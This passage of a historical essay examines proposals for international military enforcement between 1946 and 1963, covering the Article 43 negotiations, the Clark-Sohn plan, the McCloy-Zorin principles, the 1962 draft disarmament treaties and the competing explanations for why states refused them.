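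Gromyko objected that the Charter mentioned facilities and rights of passage but not bases. He said that a great power with a base in a smaller country could put political pressure on its government, and that an agreement with the Council would make the foreign troops' presence lawful and practically permanent. He also rejected a general right of passage, because the Charter left each state free to decide what rights to grant in its own agreement. The other four powers had offered some reassurance in a separate article, under which a state would keep sovereignty and command over any base it lent, but the Soviet delegation did not accept this article either.

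There was a similar disagreement over where the forces would be stationed between operations. The Americans, British and Chinese would have let each state keep its contingent anywhere it had a legal right to be. Johnson thought that having contingents already spread around the world was an advantage, because they could reach an aggressor before it achieved a *fait accompli*. The Soviet text would have confined each contingent to its own country's territory, except for those in former enemy countries. Gromyko saw no reason for troops to be in another country when the Council had not given them a task there.

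Each position suited the geography of the states that held it. American and British power depended on overseas bases, while the Soviet Union could reach much of Europe and Asia by land. The exception for former enemies covered Soviet troops in Germany, Hungary and Romania.

The five powers also disagreed about when forces should withdraw after an operation. All but the Soviet Union wanted them to leave "as soon as possible", on dates that the Council would fix. Gromyko noticed that any permanent member could then veto the decision to bring troops home. If American troops had finished an operation in Greece, for example, an American veto could have kept them there. The Soviet text required forces to go home within 30 to 90 days unless the Council decided otherwise. A Soviet veto on an extension could therefore have forced the Americans to leave, even if Greece had still been in danger.

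Gromyko reminded the Council that some troops had stayed abroad for decades as "uninvited guests". He had a point, but his own government had recently kept troops in Iran past a treaty deadline in March 1946 and withdrew them only that May.

All five powers agreed that states should normally equip and transport their own contingents. The Americans, British and Chinese wanted to let a state that could not do this ask the Council to find another country to help. Gromyko feared that powerful states would gain influence over the armies they equipped, so he accepted exceptions only by a special decision of the Council.

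France and China wanted the right to take their forces back for self-defence and "national emergencies", provided that they resumed their obligations as soon as possible. Gromyko warned that states might use this as a pretext for evading their commitments, and the British and American delegations did not accept the text either. In a smaller dispute over commanders, the French and British wanted the Council to be able to appoint separate commanders for land, sea and air under a supreme commander, whereas the American, Soviet and Chinese text mentioned only overall commanders.

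### How large a force

On 25 June 1947 the Council asked the committee for provisional estimates of the whole force. A 30 June article published with The Harvard Crimson's *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State* gives the figures. Each country's officers estimated what the Council needed altogether, not what their own country was offering, and said these estimates did not commit their governments.

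| Component of the whole force | US estimate | British estimate, with China agreeing | French estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 | 775 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 400 | 300 |
| Other aircraft | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Total aircraft | 3,800 | 1,200 | 1,275 |
| Ground divisions | 20 | 8 to 12 | 16 |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 |
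| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18 to 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 |

The British and French lists also included escort vessels and minesweepers, which the American list did not. The Soviet officers gave no figures that day, because they wanted the Council to agree on principles before it discussed numbers. They submitted an estimate by the end of July.

The French wanted nearly as many divisions as the Americans and the same number of carriers. The widest gap was in aircraft, of which the Americans wanted about three times as many as either the British or the French. That fits Johnson's idea of a force that could strike anywhere, and it would have made equal contributions harder. Each of the five permanent members would have had to supply 760 aircraft, including 250 bombers, for an equal share of the American total, compared with 240 aircraft for an equal share of the British total.

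### Ridgway's two divisions

That September, Secretary of State George Marshall asked the American officers on the Military Staff Committee to justify what the United States proposed to contribute. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's representative on the committee, gave the Army's answer to its Chief of Staff, General Dwight Eisenhower, in *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (1947). He recommended one corps of two divisions, with 50,000 to 60,000 men in all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already approved the proposal.

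Ridgway thought anything smaller than a corps would not suit American power and prestige. A single division could not fight for long periods by itself or provide the hospitals, post and recreation that Americans expected for their soldiers. It would also probably serve under a foreign commander who ranked below the commander-in-chief. If that commander were a Russian, Ridgway wrote, he might use the troops with "a brutal disregard for the value of American lives". The American public might then force the government to withdraw them, and the operation could collapse. A corps would have a senior American general who answered directly to Washington and was subject only to the operational control of the commander-in-chief.

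He did not want to offer more than a corps either, because the Army also had to occupy defeated countries, keep a general reserve and train civilian forces. Once Congress had approved the contingent and the Council had called for it, the United States could not use it elsewhere, even if national interests required that, so the Army would have to "write it off" from its available strength.

Two divisions would have been a tenth of the 20 in the American estimate of June. The United States could still have made a "comparable" contribution by giving more ships and aircraft, so the small share of ground troops did not necessarily contradict its public position. But Johnson had told the Council that the interests of the United Nations must take precedence over those of any single nation. Three months later, an American general recommended the smallest adequate contingent so that more troops would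 be available for national purposes.

The United States could have vetoed the original call for its troops, so Ridgway's worry makes sense mainly for the period after they had been deployed. The American delegation supported a text on withdrawal that let the Council fix the date, so a Soviet veto could have delayed the troops' return. Gromyko's worry was that foreign troops would not go home. The French and Chinese clause on emergencies would have eased Ridgway's problem, but his own delegation had rejected it in April. Geib, who studied American and Soviet attitudes to an international force, puts national sovereignty at the core of both.

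### A seized plant under the agreed articles

Suppose every state had ratified an Article 43 agreement containing only the 25 agreed articles, and the Atomic Development Authority had built a separation plant in Bolivia. A new Bolivian government then expels the staff and starts producing bomb material. The agreed articles allow force only if measures such as an embargo have failed or would be inadequate. Bolivia might have a bomb within a year, so the Council could reasonably decide not to wait for an embargo to work.

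If no permanent member objected, the Council could call for troops. American and British units would probably arrive first. The Council would choose where to base them during the operation, and the Military Staff Committee would direct the campaign.

Bolivia has no coast, so the force would have to cross or fly over one of its five neighbours. The agreed articles contain no general right of passage, so the Council would have to rely on rights those states had granted in their agreements or negotiate new ones. The articles also let each contingent's agreement set its own deadline for readiness. The earlier estimate for a small state allowed 16 weeks in all, including six for mobilisation. If the troops took 13 weeks to get ready and the talks about passage took another eight, the total would rise to 31 weeks, leaving 21 weeks to spare within Baruch's 12 months.

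The agreed articles would therefore have been good enough to recover the plant, but less adequate for protecting it from a second seizure. If the Council had left foreign soldiers there, it would have faced the unresolved disputes over bases and withdrawal.

The agreed articles permit the use of the contingents only by decision of the Council. If the Soviet Union seized a plant in the Urals, it could veto their use, and that would end the procedure.

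Even without the veto, Article 43 forces would have been badly suited to enforcing atomic control against the Soviet Union. The attacking force would have included a Soviet contingent under Soviet command, and a Soviet officer would have sat on the Military Staff Committee, which was to help plan the operation and then direct it. Baruch's rule would have changed the vote in the Council but not the membership of the committee, so the other powers would also have needed a separate staff.

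The force would also have been too small. In the late 1940s Western intelligence credited the Soviet army with about 175 divisions. Many of them were far below full strength, but even under the American estimate the Council would have had only 20, some of them Soviet. Under the "comparable" formula, the force would have been least useful against the country that contributed its most powerful parts. If the United States had seized Oak Ridge back from the Authority, for example, the Council would have lost the American ships and aircraft.

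Van Langenhove pointed out on 4 June that the military staffs had designed the force on the assumption that the Council would not use it in a war between great powers. An agreed article based the force's size partly on the "moral weight" behind any decision to act. As he explained it, few states would defy a decision that all five permanent members supported, so the Council would not need a large force.

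Van Langenhove could not fully accept that assumption. He said the scheme would not apply to the very wars that could break the peace of the world, although the Charter made no exception for great powers. He asked the committee for concrete proposals on rapid action, air contingents and regional sub-committees. These might have helped in Bolivia, but would not have made the force usable against the Soviet Union. He also expected people to turn to the Charter's article on self-defence if they lost faith in the Council's measures. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had already turned to that article in its first report.

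### From the 1947 adjournment to Korea

The Council provisionally adopted the 25 agreed articles in June 1947, some with amendments. It then turned to the disputed articles but could not agree on the contributions of the permanent members. On 15 July it adjourned the discussion and never resumed it. It had not discussed bases, location or withdrawal article by article.

The Military Staff Committee continued for another year after the Council stopped discussing the subject. All five delegations had submitted their estimates by 31 July, and a sub-committee spent the autumn trying to reconcile them. It reported in December, and the full committee discussed the results in the first half of 1948. In *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*, Vasiliev (1948) informed the Council that the committee could make no further progress until the Council resolved the disagreements over principles. Lieutenant-General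 Vasiliev was the Soviet member, and his delegation had wanted from the beginning to settle principles before numbers.

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council therefore had no forces to call on. It could act only because the Soviet delegate had been boycotting its meetings since January to protest the Nationalist government's continued hold on China's seat. On 27 June the Council recommended that members help South Korea. On 7 July it recommended that they put their troops under a unified command led by the United States, and asked it to name the commander. Truman chose General MacArthur. Sixteen member states, including the United States, eventually sent combat troops.

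The Council had asked for these troops but had not ordered anyone to send them. MacArthur took his orders from Washington, not from the Military Staff Committee. Truman did not ask Congress to authorise the war. The Participation Act would have let him answer the Council's call under an agreement that Congress had approved, but no such agreement existed, so his administration relied mainly on his powers as commander-in-chief. The limits on contingents that Congress had written in 1945 were never used.

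The Korean War provided evidence for both sides of the 1947 argument. The first American divisions came from nearby Japan, which fits Johnson's case for bases, although the Soviet text would also have allowed troops in a former enemy country. Many of the smaller contingents relied on the United States for supplies, the kind of dependence Gromyko had warned about. American troops also stayed in South Korea for decades after the fighting, under a treaty with its government.

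The Soviet delegate returned in August 1950 and could then veto further action. On 3 November the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Under it, if a veto prevented the Council from responding to aggression, the Assembly could meet at short notice and recommend measures to members, including the use of force. The resolution also asked each state to keep units in its own armed forces that could promptly serve the United Nations if the Council or the Assembly recommended it.

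These units differed from the contingents of Article 43 because a state remained free to refuse them. It would make them available according to its own constitutional processes and keep its right to use them in self-defence. France and China had sought a similar freedom in 1947. The arrangement avoided the Soviet veto by giving up the Council's power to compel states.

At the same session the Assembly rejected a proposal to use Article 106 until the agreements existed. It also asked the Council to devise measures for applying Articles 43, 45, 46 and 47 as soon as possible. According to the United Nations guide, the Council did not consider the request.

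## Plans for a standing United Nations force, 1958 to 1963

After the Korean War and the Uniting for Peace resolution, the United Nations still depended on troops that governments were free to withhold. Secretary-General Trygve Lie had proposed that the organisation have its own men, first in a guard, then in a legion and then in a volunteer reserve. Governments did not support him, and none of these units could have fought a national army. In 1958 two American lawyers published a design for a standing force that was meant to be able to do so.

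### The Clark-Sohn plan

*World Peace through World Law*, by Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, is a rewritten United Nations Charter with a commentary. Clark was a New York lawyer who had drafted much of the American conscription act of 1940, and Sohn taught law at Harvard. World Federalist Movement–Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* recommends the book as the clearest plan from the old world federalist movement, which wanted a world government with limited powers to prevent war. Under their charter, every state would disarm over about a decade until it had only police. Over the same years, the United Nations would build up a Peace Force, which would become the world's only army.

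The standing part of the force would have between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time volunteers, and the General Assembly would set the number each year. The force would also have a reserve of partly trained individuals. No nation could supply more than 3 per cent of the men. A force of 600,000 could therefore include at most 18,000 Americans, about a third the size of the corps General Ridgway had wanted to offer in 1947. The United Nations would pay the soldiers and equip them, at first with arms the disarming states gave up. It would station them in smaller countries around the world, with no more than a tenth of the force in any one region.

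A new Military Staff Committee of five people from smaller nations would direct the force and answer to an Executive Council, which would replace the Security Council. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would always be among the council's 17 members, but no member would have a veto. Important decisions would need at least 12 votes.

These rules dealt with several complaints from 1947. British soldiers would not have served under a British general who could ask London for instructions. The 3 per cent limit would have made it much harder for one power to dominate the force, which Gromyko had feared. No Soviet officer would have helped to plan an operation against the Soviet Union.

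The same safeguards made the force weak against the largest countries. The plan let each state keep two police officers for every thousand people, up to 500,000. The Soviet Union had about 209 million people in 1959, so it could have kept 418,000 police, and the United States about 359,000. A Peace Force of 200,000 would have been smaller than either. Even at full strength, it could have had only 60,000 soldiers in the region nearest to a violator. The Peace Force would probably have won a battle, because it would have had tanks and aircraft while the police had light weapons, but controlling a hostile country afterwards would have been much harder.

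### Bombs that inspectors might miss

In 1946 the negotiators worried mainly about bombs that somebody might build. By the mid-1950s the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, and a government that hid 1 per cent of such a stock would have kept over twenty. The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) reports that Sohn thought inspectors could control future production, but wanted a United Nations police force with enough atomic weapons to offset any bombs the big powers concealed.

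In the book, Clark and Sohn gave the force more restricted access to nuclear weapons. A separate United Nations nuclear authority would keep them, and the Peace Force could receive them only if the General Assembly declared that somebody had used a nuclear weapon or was about to use one. The force's commanders would have found it harder to stage a coup because they would have had no bombs in normal times. But if a state openly built a separation plant and had not yet threatened anyone with a bomb, the force would have had to stop it with conventional weapons.

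The idea of an international nuclear force was older than the United Nations. In *Atoms for Police*, a history of the American proposals, Musto (2020) traces it to a handwritten note of May 1944 by James Conant, who later sat on Acheson's committee. Conant imagined an international commission with an arsenal in Canada, an air force and 10,000 guards. In November 1945 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, proposed giving the Security Council five bomber squadrons at five bases, with 25 atomic bombs among them. No nation would supply more than a fifth of the men, and a tax on international travel would pay for them.

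Stassen scaled back his proposal once he was in government. In 1956, as President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, he suggested that each nuclear power assign a squadron to the United Nations. A Swede or an Austrian might nominally command the American squadron, but it would stay on a base in the United States with an entirely American staff. The United Nations could not use it without American consent. Stassen admitted that the arrangement might be "largely symbolic".

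The State Department still objected. According to Musto, officials pointed out that the chairmanship of the Military Staff Committee rotated every month, so American nuclear forces might come under Russian direction. They also doubted that a symbolic force would persuade other countries to do without bombs.

Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, secretly proposed a more serious version in 1958. His World Peace Authority would have had small nuclear weapons, perhaps from its own factories, and clear superiority over every disarmed state. American officials replied that the United Nations had not developed far enough for this to be feasible. Their objection was reasonable, but the United Nations was unlikely to develop in that way while its strongest members kept all the weapons.

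### What McCloy and Zorin agreed

In September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called on the General Assembly to abolish all national armed forces within four years, a goal diplomats called general and complete disarmament. This goal made a standing force a subject for official negotiation, because disarmed states would need some other protection. Kennedy preferred smaller steps such as a ban on nuclear tests, but Musto writes that Soviet propaganda, the allies and world opinion pushed his administration to offer a plan of its own.

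President Kennedy's negotiator was John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee with Conant. McCloy met the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin in Washington, Moscow and New York during the summer of 1961, and on 20 September their governments announced eight principles. The United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961) would leave states only the non-nuclear arms they needed for internal order. Inspectors would have unrestricted access "without veto" to all places necessary for verification. States would supply an international peace force with "agreed manpower" and "agreed types" of weapons, and the force should be able to deter or suppress any use of arms that violated the Charter.

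The United Nations force proposed in the McCloy-Zorin statement of 1961 went well beyond anything the Soviet Union had accepted in 1946. But McCloy and Zorin had not settled who would command the force or who could order it into action. The ban on nuclear weapons applied to states, which left open whether the force itself could have them.

The Americans and Soviets had also failed to agree on what inspectors could count. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons that states kept as well as those they destroyed, but he dropped a sentence to that effect when Zorin refused it. If the Soviet Union had scrapped 300 missiles in front of inspectors, the Americans would still not have known whether it had 200 left or 2,000. Nobody could decide how strong the peace force had to be without knowing what weapons it might face.

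### Two draft treaties

Five days later Kennedy presented the American programme to the General Assembly. The U.S. Department of State's *Freedom From War* (1961) divided disarmament into three stages. The peace force would start in Stage II and grow until no state had the military power to challenge it. States would give up all weapons, including those of mass destruction, "other than those required for a United Nations Peace Force" and for internal order. The Americans deliberately left room in this wording for the force to have nuclear weapons. Musto found that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had asked for changes to an earlier draft because it would have ruled such weapons out.

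The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty to a new disarmament conference in Geneva on 15 March 1962, and the United States followed with an outline on 18 April. Both returned to the agreements between states and the Security Council under Article 43. The Soviet draft required states to conclude these agreements before the treaty took effect. The American outline, in the copy that the United Nations circulated, called for a study of whether states could conclude them promptly.

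| | Clark-Sohn plan, 1958 | Soviet draft, March 1962 | American outline, April 1962 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troops | Volunteers whom the United Nations recruits and pays | National contingents, then police units once armies are gone | Manpower that states agree to provide |
| Command | Five people from smaller nations, under the Executive Council | National commanders, then a joint command of the communist, Western and neutral groups | Left to an agreement during Stage I |
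| Veto over using the force | None | Kept in the Security Council | No new rule, so the Charter's veto remains |
| Nuclear weapons | In separate custody, for use only against nuclear attack or the threat of it | None | Left open |
| Final strength | 200,000 to 600,000, with a reserve | Police units with light firearms | Enough that no state could challenge it |

The Soviet draft was close to what Gromyko had wanted in 1947. Contingents would stay on their own territory until the Security Council called for them, but the agreements would now include a right of passage. In the final stage, however, all three groups in the joint command would have had to agree on every question. If the Council had sent police units to Hungary, for instance, the communist representatives could have stopped them at the border even after the Soviet Union had voted for the operation.

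The Americans proposed a much stronger force but postponed nearly every decision about it. Governments would negotiate its mission, size, command, financing and weapons during Stage I, and the force would come into being in the first year of Stage II.

The American outline of April 1962 made it easier for a great power to halt disarmament than the plan of September 1961 had. Under the earlier plan, a new International Disarmament Organization would have decided when each stage was complete. Under the outline, any permanent member of the organization's Control Council could object, and after a delay of up to three months the question would go to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. The United States or the Soviet Union could therefore have refused to enter Stage II, and the force would never have existed.

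The United States or the Soviet Union could also have stopped disarming at the end of Stage II. Under the American figures, each would cut its main weapons by 30 per cent in Stage I and by half of the remainder in Stage II, leaving 35 per cent. If their armies began at the 2.1 million men in the September programme, each would still have had 1.05 million, along with some nuclear weapons. A new peace force could by then have acted against a small state such as Bolivia, but not against either of these powers.

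The outline had a clever answer to the old Soviet complaint that inspectors would give American bombers a list of targets. A country would divide its territory into zones and declare the total weapons in each, but it would reveal their exact locations only in the zones that other countries picked for inspection. Inspectors would reach the whole country by the end of Stage III.

### The argument at Geneva

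Zorin soon accused the Americans of wanting a nuclear-armed force so they could prolong the nuclear threat and dominate other peoples. The Soviet government had recently seen a United Nations force at work in the Congo, and blamed it for the fall and murder of Patrice Lumumba, the country's first prime minister, whom the Soviets had supported.

Arthur Dean, the American delegate, replied that his government did not insist on nuclear weapons for the force but would not rule them out, because some irresponsible government might have hidden a few bombs. He argued that a force without nuclear weapons would "keep the mice in their cages while the lions went roaming freely". India wanted the force to have only light arms. Britain supported Dean in public, but Musto reports that it privately asked the Americans to clarify their position. Canada conceded that the West looked as if it wanted to keep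 the nuclear threat indefinitely.

Dean was right that a lightly armed force could not face a government with twenty hidden bombs. In September 1962 the Soviet Union offered its own answer, agreeing that it and the United States could each keep a small number of intercontinental missiles until the end of the second stage. The missiles would have given each country its own protection against cheating until they were removed, but hidden bombs would have been most valuable after that.

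### Schelling's problem: a large state rearms

The American phrase about a force that no state could challenge did not explain how to create one. Thomas Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) treated the force as a problem in military strategy. Schelling, an economist who had written a well-known book on threats and bargaining, was interested in how the force would deal with large industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons. He did not expect to find an ideal strategy, since the great powers had enough trouble finding one for themselves. The force might try to deter such a country from rearming, occupy it early or punish it afterwards, and each task would require a different kind of force.

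After disarming under a treaty, the Soviet Union might expel the inspectors and restart a plutonium works in the Urals. To deter this, the force would need a threat that Soviet leaders believed. A nuclear threat would take few people, and one critic of Stassen's 1945 plan put its staff at about 5,000. But the force's bombs would have to survive an attack with any bombs the Soviet Union had hidden, so it would need many scattered bases or submarines. Soviet leaders would also have to believe that an international council would destroy a city because a factory had reopened. In the late 1950s, Schelling asked whether an international authority would find, as the United States had, that threats of massive retaliation lacked credibility.

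A force that occupied suspect plants before any bombs existed would need transport aircraft, infantry who could leave within days, and engineers who knew how to shut down a reactor, but no nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union had twenty suspect plants and each needed 3,000 soldiers, 60,000 would be enough, provided nobody resisted. Clark and Sohn's force could have had that many nearby. At the end of 1945 the United States had roughly 350,000 troops in Japan, a country of about 72 million people that had already surrendered. At the same ratio of troops to population, occupying the whole Soviet Union would have taken about a million, far more than the largest standing force that Clark and Sohn allowed.

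Occupation would also require an early decision. In the first weeks the council might know only that some inspectors had gone home and that a plant was using more electricity. By the time the council had firm evidence, the Soviet Union might have recalled its former soldiers or finished a bomb. The council would have to choose between invading a great power on weak evidence and waiting until the invasion needed a much larger army.

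Punishment would come after the state had rearmed. A blockade could hurt Britain or Japan, which depended on imported food, but would hurt the Soviet Union much less. Bombing the plants would take a large air force and good intelligence about where they were. If the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, the force would need more of them, and Soviet retaliation would fall on the small countries that hosted the force's bases. Those countries, also disarmed, might well ask the force to leave before it attacked.

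A force that could do all three would need long-range nuclear weapons and an army of a million or more. It would then be the strongest military power on earth, and member states would have to worry about what else it might do. Even the minimum Clark-Sohn force could usually have carried out an early occupation of a small country without a protector.

Schelling observed that NATO could not openly plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. A United Nations force would have had the same problem on a larger scale, since its most important plans would have been for invading the United States and the Soviet Union, both of which would have helped pay its staff. Clark and Sohn's proposed committee from smaller nations would have kept American and Soviet officers out of the top command, but not out of every planning office.

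Schelling (2009) returned to disarmament in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, fearing that countries without nuclear weapons would race to rebuild them in a crisis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, replied that powers willing to disarm would have less reason to panic because they would first have created a robust enforcement system, with a swift conventional response to any violation. That is plausible if the system works, but the Center assumes that somebody has already solved the enforcement problem of 1963.

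### Niebuhr and the world federalists

Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian and prominent American writer on foreign policy, argued in his 1949 essay *The Illusion of World Government* that even a strong enough force would fail. He reasoned that most people obey the law because they belong to a community and broadly accept its idea of justice, so the police have to coerce only a small minority. In his view, a police force cannot create such a community, and if half the population rejects the government's authority, using force against them means civil war.

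World federalists often compared their project to the American constitution of 1787. Niebuhr answered that the thirteen states had already fought a war together and had a good deal in common before they formed a federal government. He also doubted that fear of the bomb would create a world community. Peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had formed a community because they feared each other.

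The federalists replied that law and community strengthen each other, and that Americans had become more of a nation by living under common institutions. Robert Hutchins, who ran the University of Chicago and chaired a committee that drafted a world constitution, thought that Niebuhr wanted the world community to be nearly perfect before it had a government. Clark and Sohn could make a more modest reply, because their organisation would have had power only over war and disarmament. Russians and Americans could agree that neither should build bombs without agreeing about property or religion.

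Federalists also wanted world law to apply to individuals, so that if an official hid weapons, the organisation could arrest him without making war on his country. The idea is attractive but, like Baruch's proposal for trials, it would fail if the official's own government protected him.

The American example supports Niebuhr's argument more than the federalists admitted. The United States had had common institutions for over seventy years when civil war broke out in 1861. But the federal government won and the country held together afterwards, so force can sometimes preserve a divided community. The North could do this because it was much stronger than the South and its people supported the war for four years.

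The United Nations force in the Congo, which had nearly 20,000 troops at its peak, ended the secession of the province of Katanga in January 1963. The UN had thus used force successfully without a world community behind it. But Katanga was weak and no great power was willing to fight for it, and the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for the operation. Niebuhr's argument seems too strong for cases like Katanga, but it is much more convincing for a conflict with one of the powers that supply the money and the troops.

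### How far the plans got

No government sponsored the Clark-Sohn plan, but it had an audience among American liberals. *Peace* (Van Slyck, 1963), a citizen's guide to disarmament and a stronger United Nations, had a preface by Senator Hubert Humphrey, a future vice-president. A fund for education about world peace through world law held the book's copyright. But the plan depended on amending the Charter, which any permanent member could prevent. World Federalist Movement–Canada also thinks Clark and Sohn were very late, since the best opportunity came with the Allied victory in 1945.

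The McCloy-Zorin principles got furthest because they postponed the hardest questions. The General Assembly welcomed them in December 1961, but the American government never regarded them as more than a starting point. According to a note in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk telephoned the White House the evening before the principles were released. He was sure the government could live with the text but thought it needed careful explanation because it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan".

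The Geneva conference discussed the two draft treaties at length. According to a progress report to the United Nations, the delegates had covered the preamble, the general provisions and the first two stages, including the articles on keeping the peace. The American and Soviet co-chairmen produced a working draft of the preamble, but the conference never agreed on a treaty. The Americans would not disarm without a strong force, which the Soviet Union would accept only with the power to block it. The American plan also met resistance at home, where some newspapers imagined the peace force attacking the United States.

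By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had turned to smaller agreements. In June they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, an idea from the American outline for reducing the risk of war. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty provides for no inspectors or armed force, and any party can withdraw on three months' notice.

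## Why states refused: the explanations compared

Between 1946 and 1963, governments declined three times to give an international body the power to coerce states. They did not agree to punish atomic violations without a veto, they never concluded the Article 43 agreements, and they never created the peace force proposed in the disarmament plans. Officials at the time and historians since have offered six main explanations. Most of these concern the Baruch Plan, so the other two refusals can help test them.

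### Attachment to the bomb

The simplest explanation is that neither government would give up the bomb. It assumes that each leadership expected atomic weapons to protect it better than a treaty could, and that every serious scheme required states to give up these weapons. If both assumptions are true, each government would offer only terms that let its own program continue.

Good evidence supports the American half. *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's study for Congress, quotes a July 1946 letter in which Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Zaidi and Dafoe explain why many officials agreed. The bomb made up for a shrinking army and seemed to give American diplomats leverage. Few officials feared an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead. The American war plan Pincher assumed that the monopoly would probably last until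 1956. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, Groves compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with an automobile.

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that choices about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation depended on how long the American atomic monopoly would last. A government gives up little by trading away a lead it expects to lose soon. Bush and Conant, who later sat on Acheson's committee, wrote in September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could provide security after that. The first Soviet test came five years after their memorandum and four years after Hiroshima.

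The Soviet half of the explanation rests mainly on Stalin's crash program and Gromyko's later opinion. Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that might lock in an American advantage, even briefly. "Close" is too strong for 1946, when Soviet engineers were still struggling with their first experimental reactor, but it is more accurate for the time of the 1948 votes.

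Attachment to the bomb cannot explain why Article 43 failed, because the article would not have required any state to give up atomic weapons. It also does not explain why the two governments valued the bomb more than a treaty. If they kept it because they did not trust the treaty's enforcement, their attachment was partly a result of the enforcement problem, not a separate cause.

### A hostile majority

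Soviet officials also expected to be outvoted. Without a veto, a control body would decide by majority, and the United States could usually count on a majority. They therefore expected the body to serve American purposes, whatever its charter said. Skobeltsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, wrote in 1946 that any such organisation would in reality probably be American, as Zaidi and Dafoe report.

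The votes of 1946 to 1948 supported his view. Soviet concessions also fit this explanation. The Soviet Union accepted majority voting on the daily work of inspectors but not on punishment, where a hostile majority could do the most harm.

Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the talks whom Wu cites, thinks the Americans missed an opportunity. In 1947 the Soviet delegation repeated its offer to let the control bodies decide by majority "in appropriate cases". The Americans could have asked which cases it meant, and the argument might have moved from the veto to the powers of the control commission, a much less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch for refusing to bargain, but Baruch had resigned in January, so his successors must share the blame.

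Voting strength also helps explain American policy. In 1946, when it had a safe majority in the United Nations, the United States offered to give up its veto on punishments for atomic violations. By 1962 the United Nations had more than 100 members, many of them newly independent and nonaligned, and under the American disarmament outline, disputes over its stages would go to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. The United States cast its first veto in 1970. The explanation fits badly only for 1945, when the Americans insisted on a veto for themselves even though they could already expect most members to side with them.

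### What inspectors would have seen

Another explanation is the closed nature of Soviet society. Inspectors thorough enough to find a hidden plant would also have seen much that the Soviet Union kept hidden for its security, so any inspection good enough for the United States would have endangered the Soviet Union. According to Time, the Russians could not reconcile inspection with national security. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both governments.

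Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, put the Soviet case to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. Yet, he argued, it was asking the Soviet Union to give up both advantages immediately, and would decide only afterwards whether to continue negotiating.

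The Soviet fear had some basis. Several American generals, including Spaatz, whom Baruch had consulted, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country. Zaidi and Dafoe include better intelligence about Soviet atomic sites among the conditions that could have made a preventive strike realistic. The first stage of the Baruch Plan would have provided that intelligence.

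The United States also had secrets. It had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and a Soviet leader who knew this would have found its arsenal less frightening. It was also secretly trying to buy up the world's rich uranium ore.

Secrecy became less of an obstacle later. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. By then satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for over 25 years, so the inspectors had less to reveal, and Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the country anyway. In 1946 the Soviet government still had almost everything to hide. But secrecy does not explain the quarrels over Article 43, which provided for troops and bases, not inspectors.

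### An empty promise to fight

Acheson thought Baruch's punishments were empty. He reasoned that only a war could stop a great power, and that no treaty could make governments go to war. Lilienthal's board had accepted the first point from the start. Wu reports that it expected a violation to lead to war, and that one person involved in drafting the report illustrated this with a story in which the ruler of Ruritania, an imaginary small kingdom, seizes an atomic plant. He needs about a year to make a bomb, and in the meantime the other members go to war and bomb the plant. The example is less reassuring if the violator is a great power such as the Soviet Union.

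American policy between 1945 and 1949 is the best evidence for Acheson's view. The United States had the only atomic bombs and a strong reason to stop the Soviet program, and no Soviet vote could have prevented an attack, but it did not attack. Zaidi and Dafoe's crude estimate is that a strike would probably have led to a general war, with millions of deaths and Soviet troops occupying much of Europe for at least a year. They also give reasons other than Acheson's for American restraint, including war-weariness and overconfidence about the American lead.

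Acheson's argument shows why the clause would have done little to protect the United States, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union resisted it so hard. Wallace argued publicly in September 1946 that the veto was meaningless in an atomic treaty, because after a violation the other signatories could do as they liked, including declare war. If Soviet leaders had believed this, they could have conceded the point with little risk and embarrassed Baruch. Instead they fought the clause for two years, presumably because they thought a vote against them would have some effect, such as giving the United States legal cover for a war or bringing hesitant governments onto its side.

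### Whose troops would go

The United States had its own objection to an international body that could order force. Such a body can coerce a state only with troops that will obey it, and in the 1940s many of the best troops would have been American. Neither the President nor Congress would let other governments send them to war. Wu cites the historian Ruth Russell, who writes that during the drafting of the Charter, American experts tried for a long time to find a voting formula that would let the Council override a permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not allow American forces to be sent into unknown future actions "without U.S. consent", and nobody thought Congress would agree to it.

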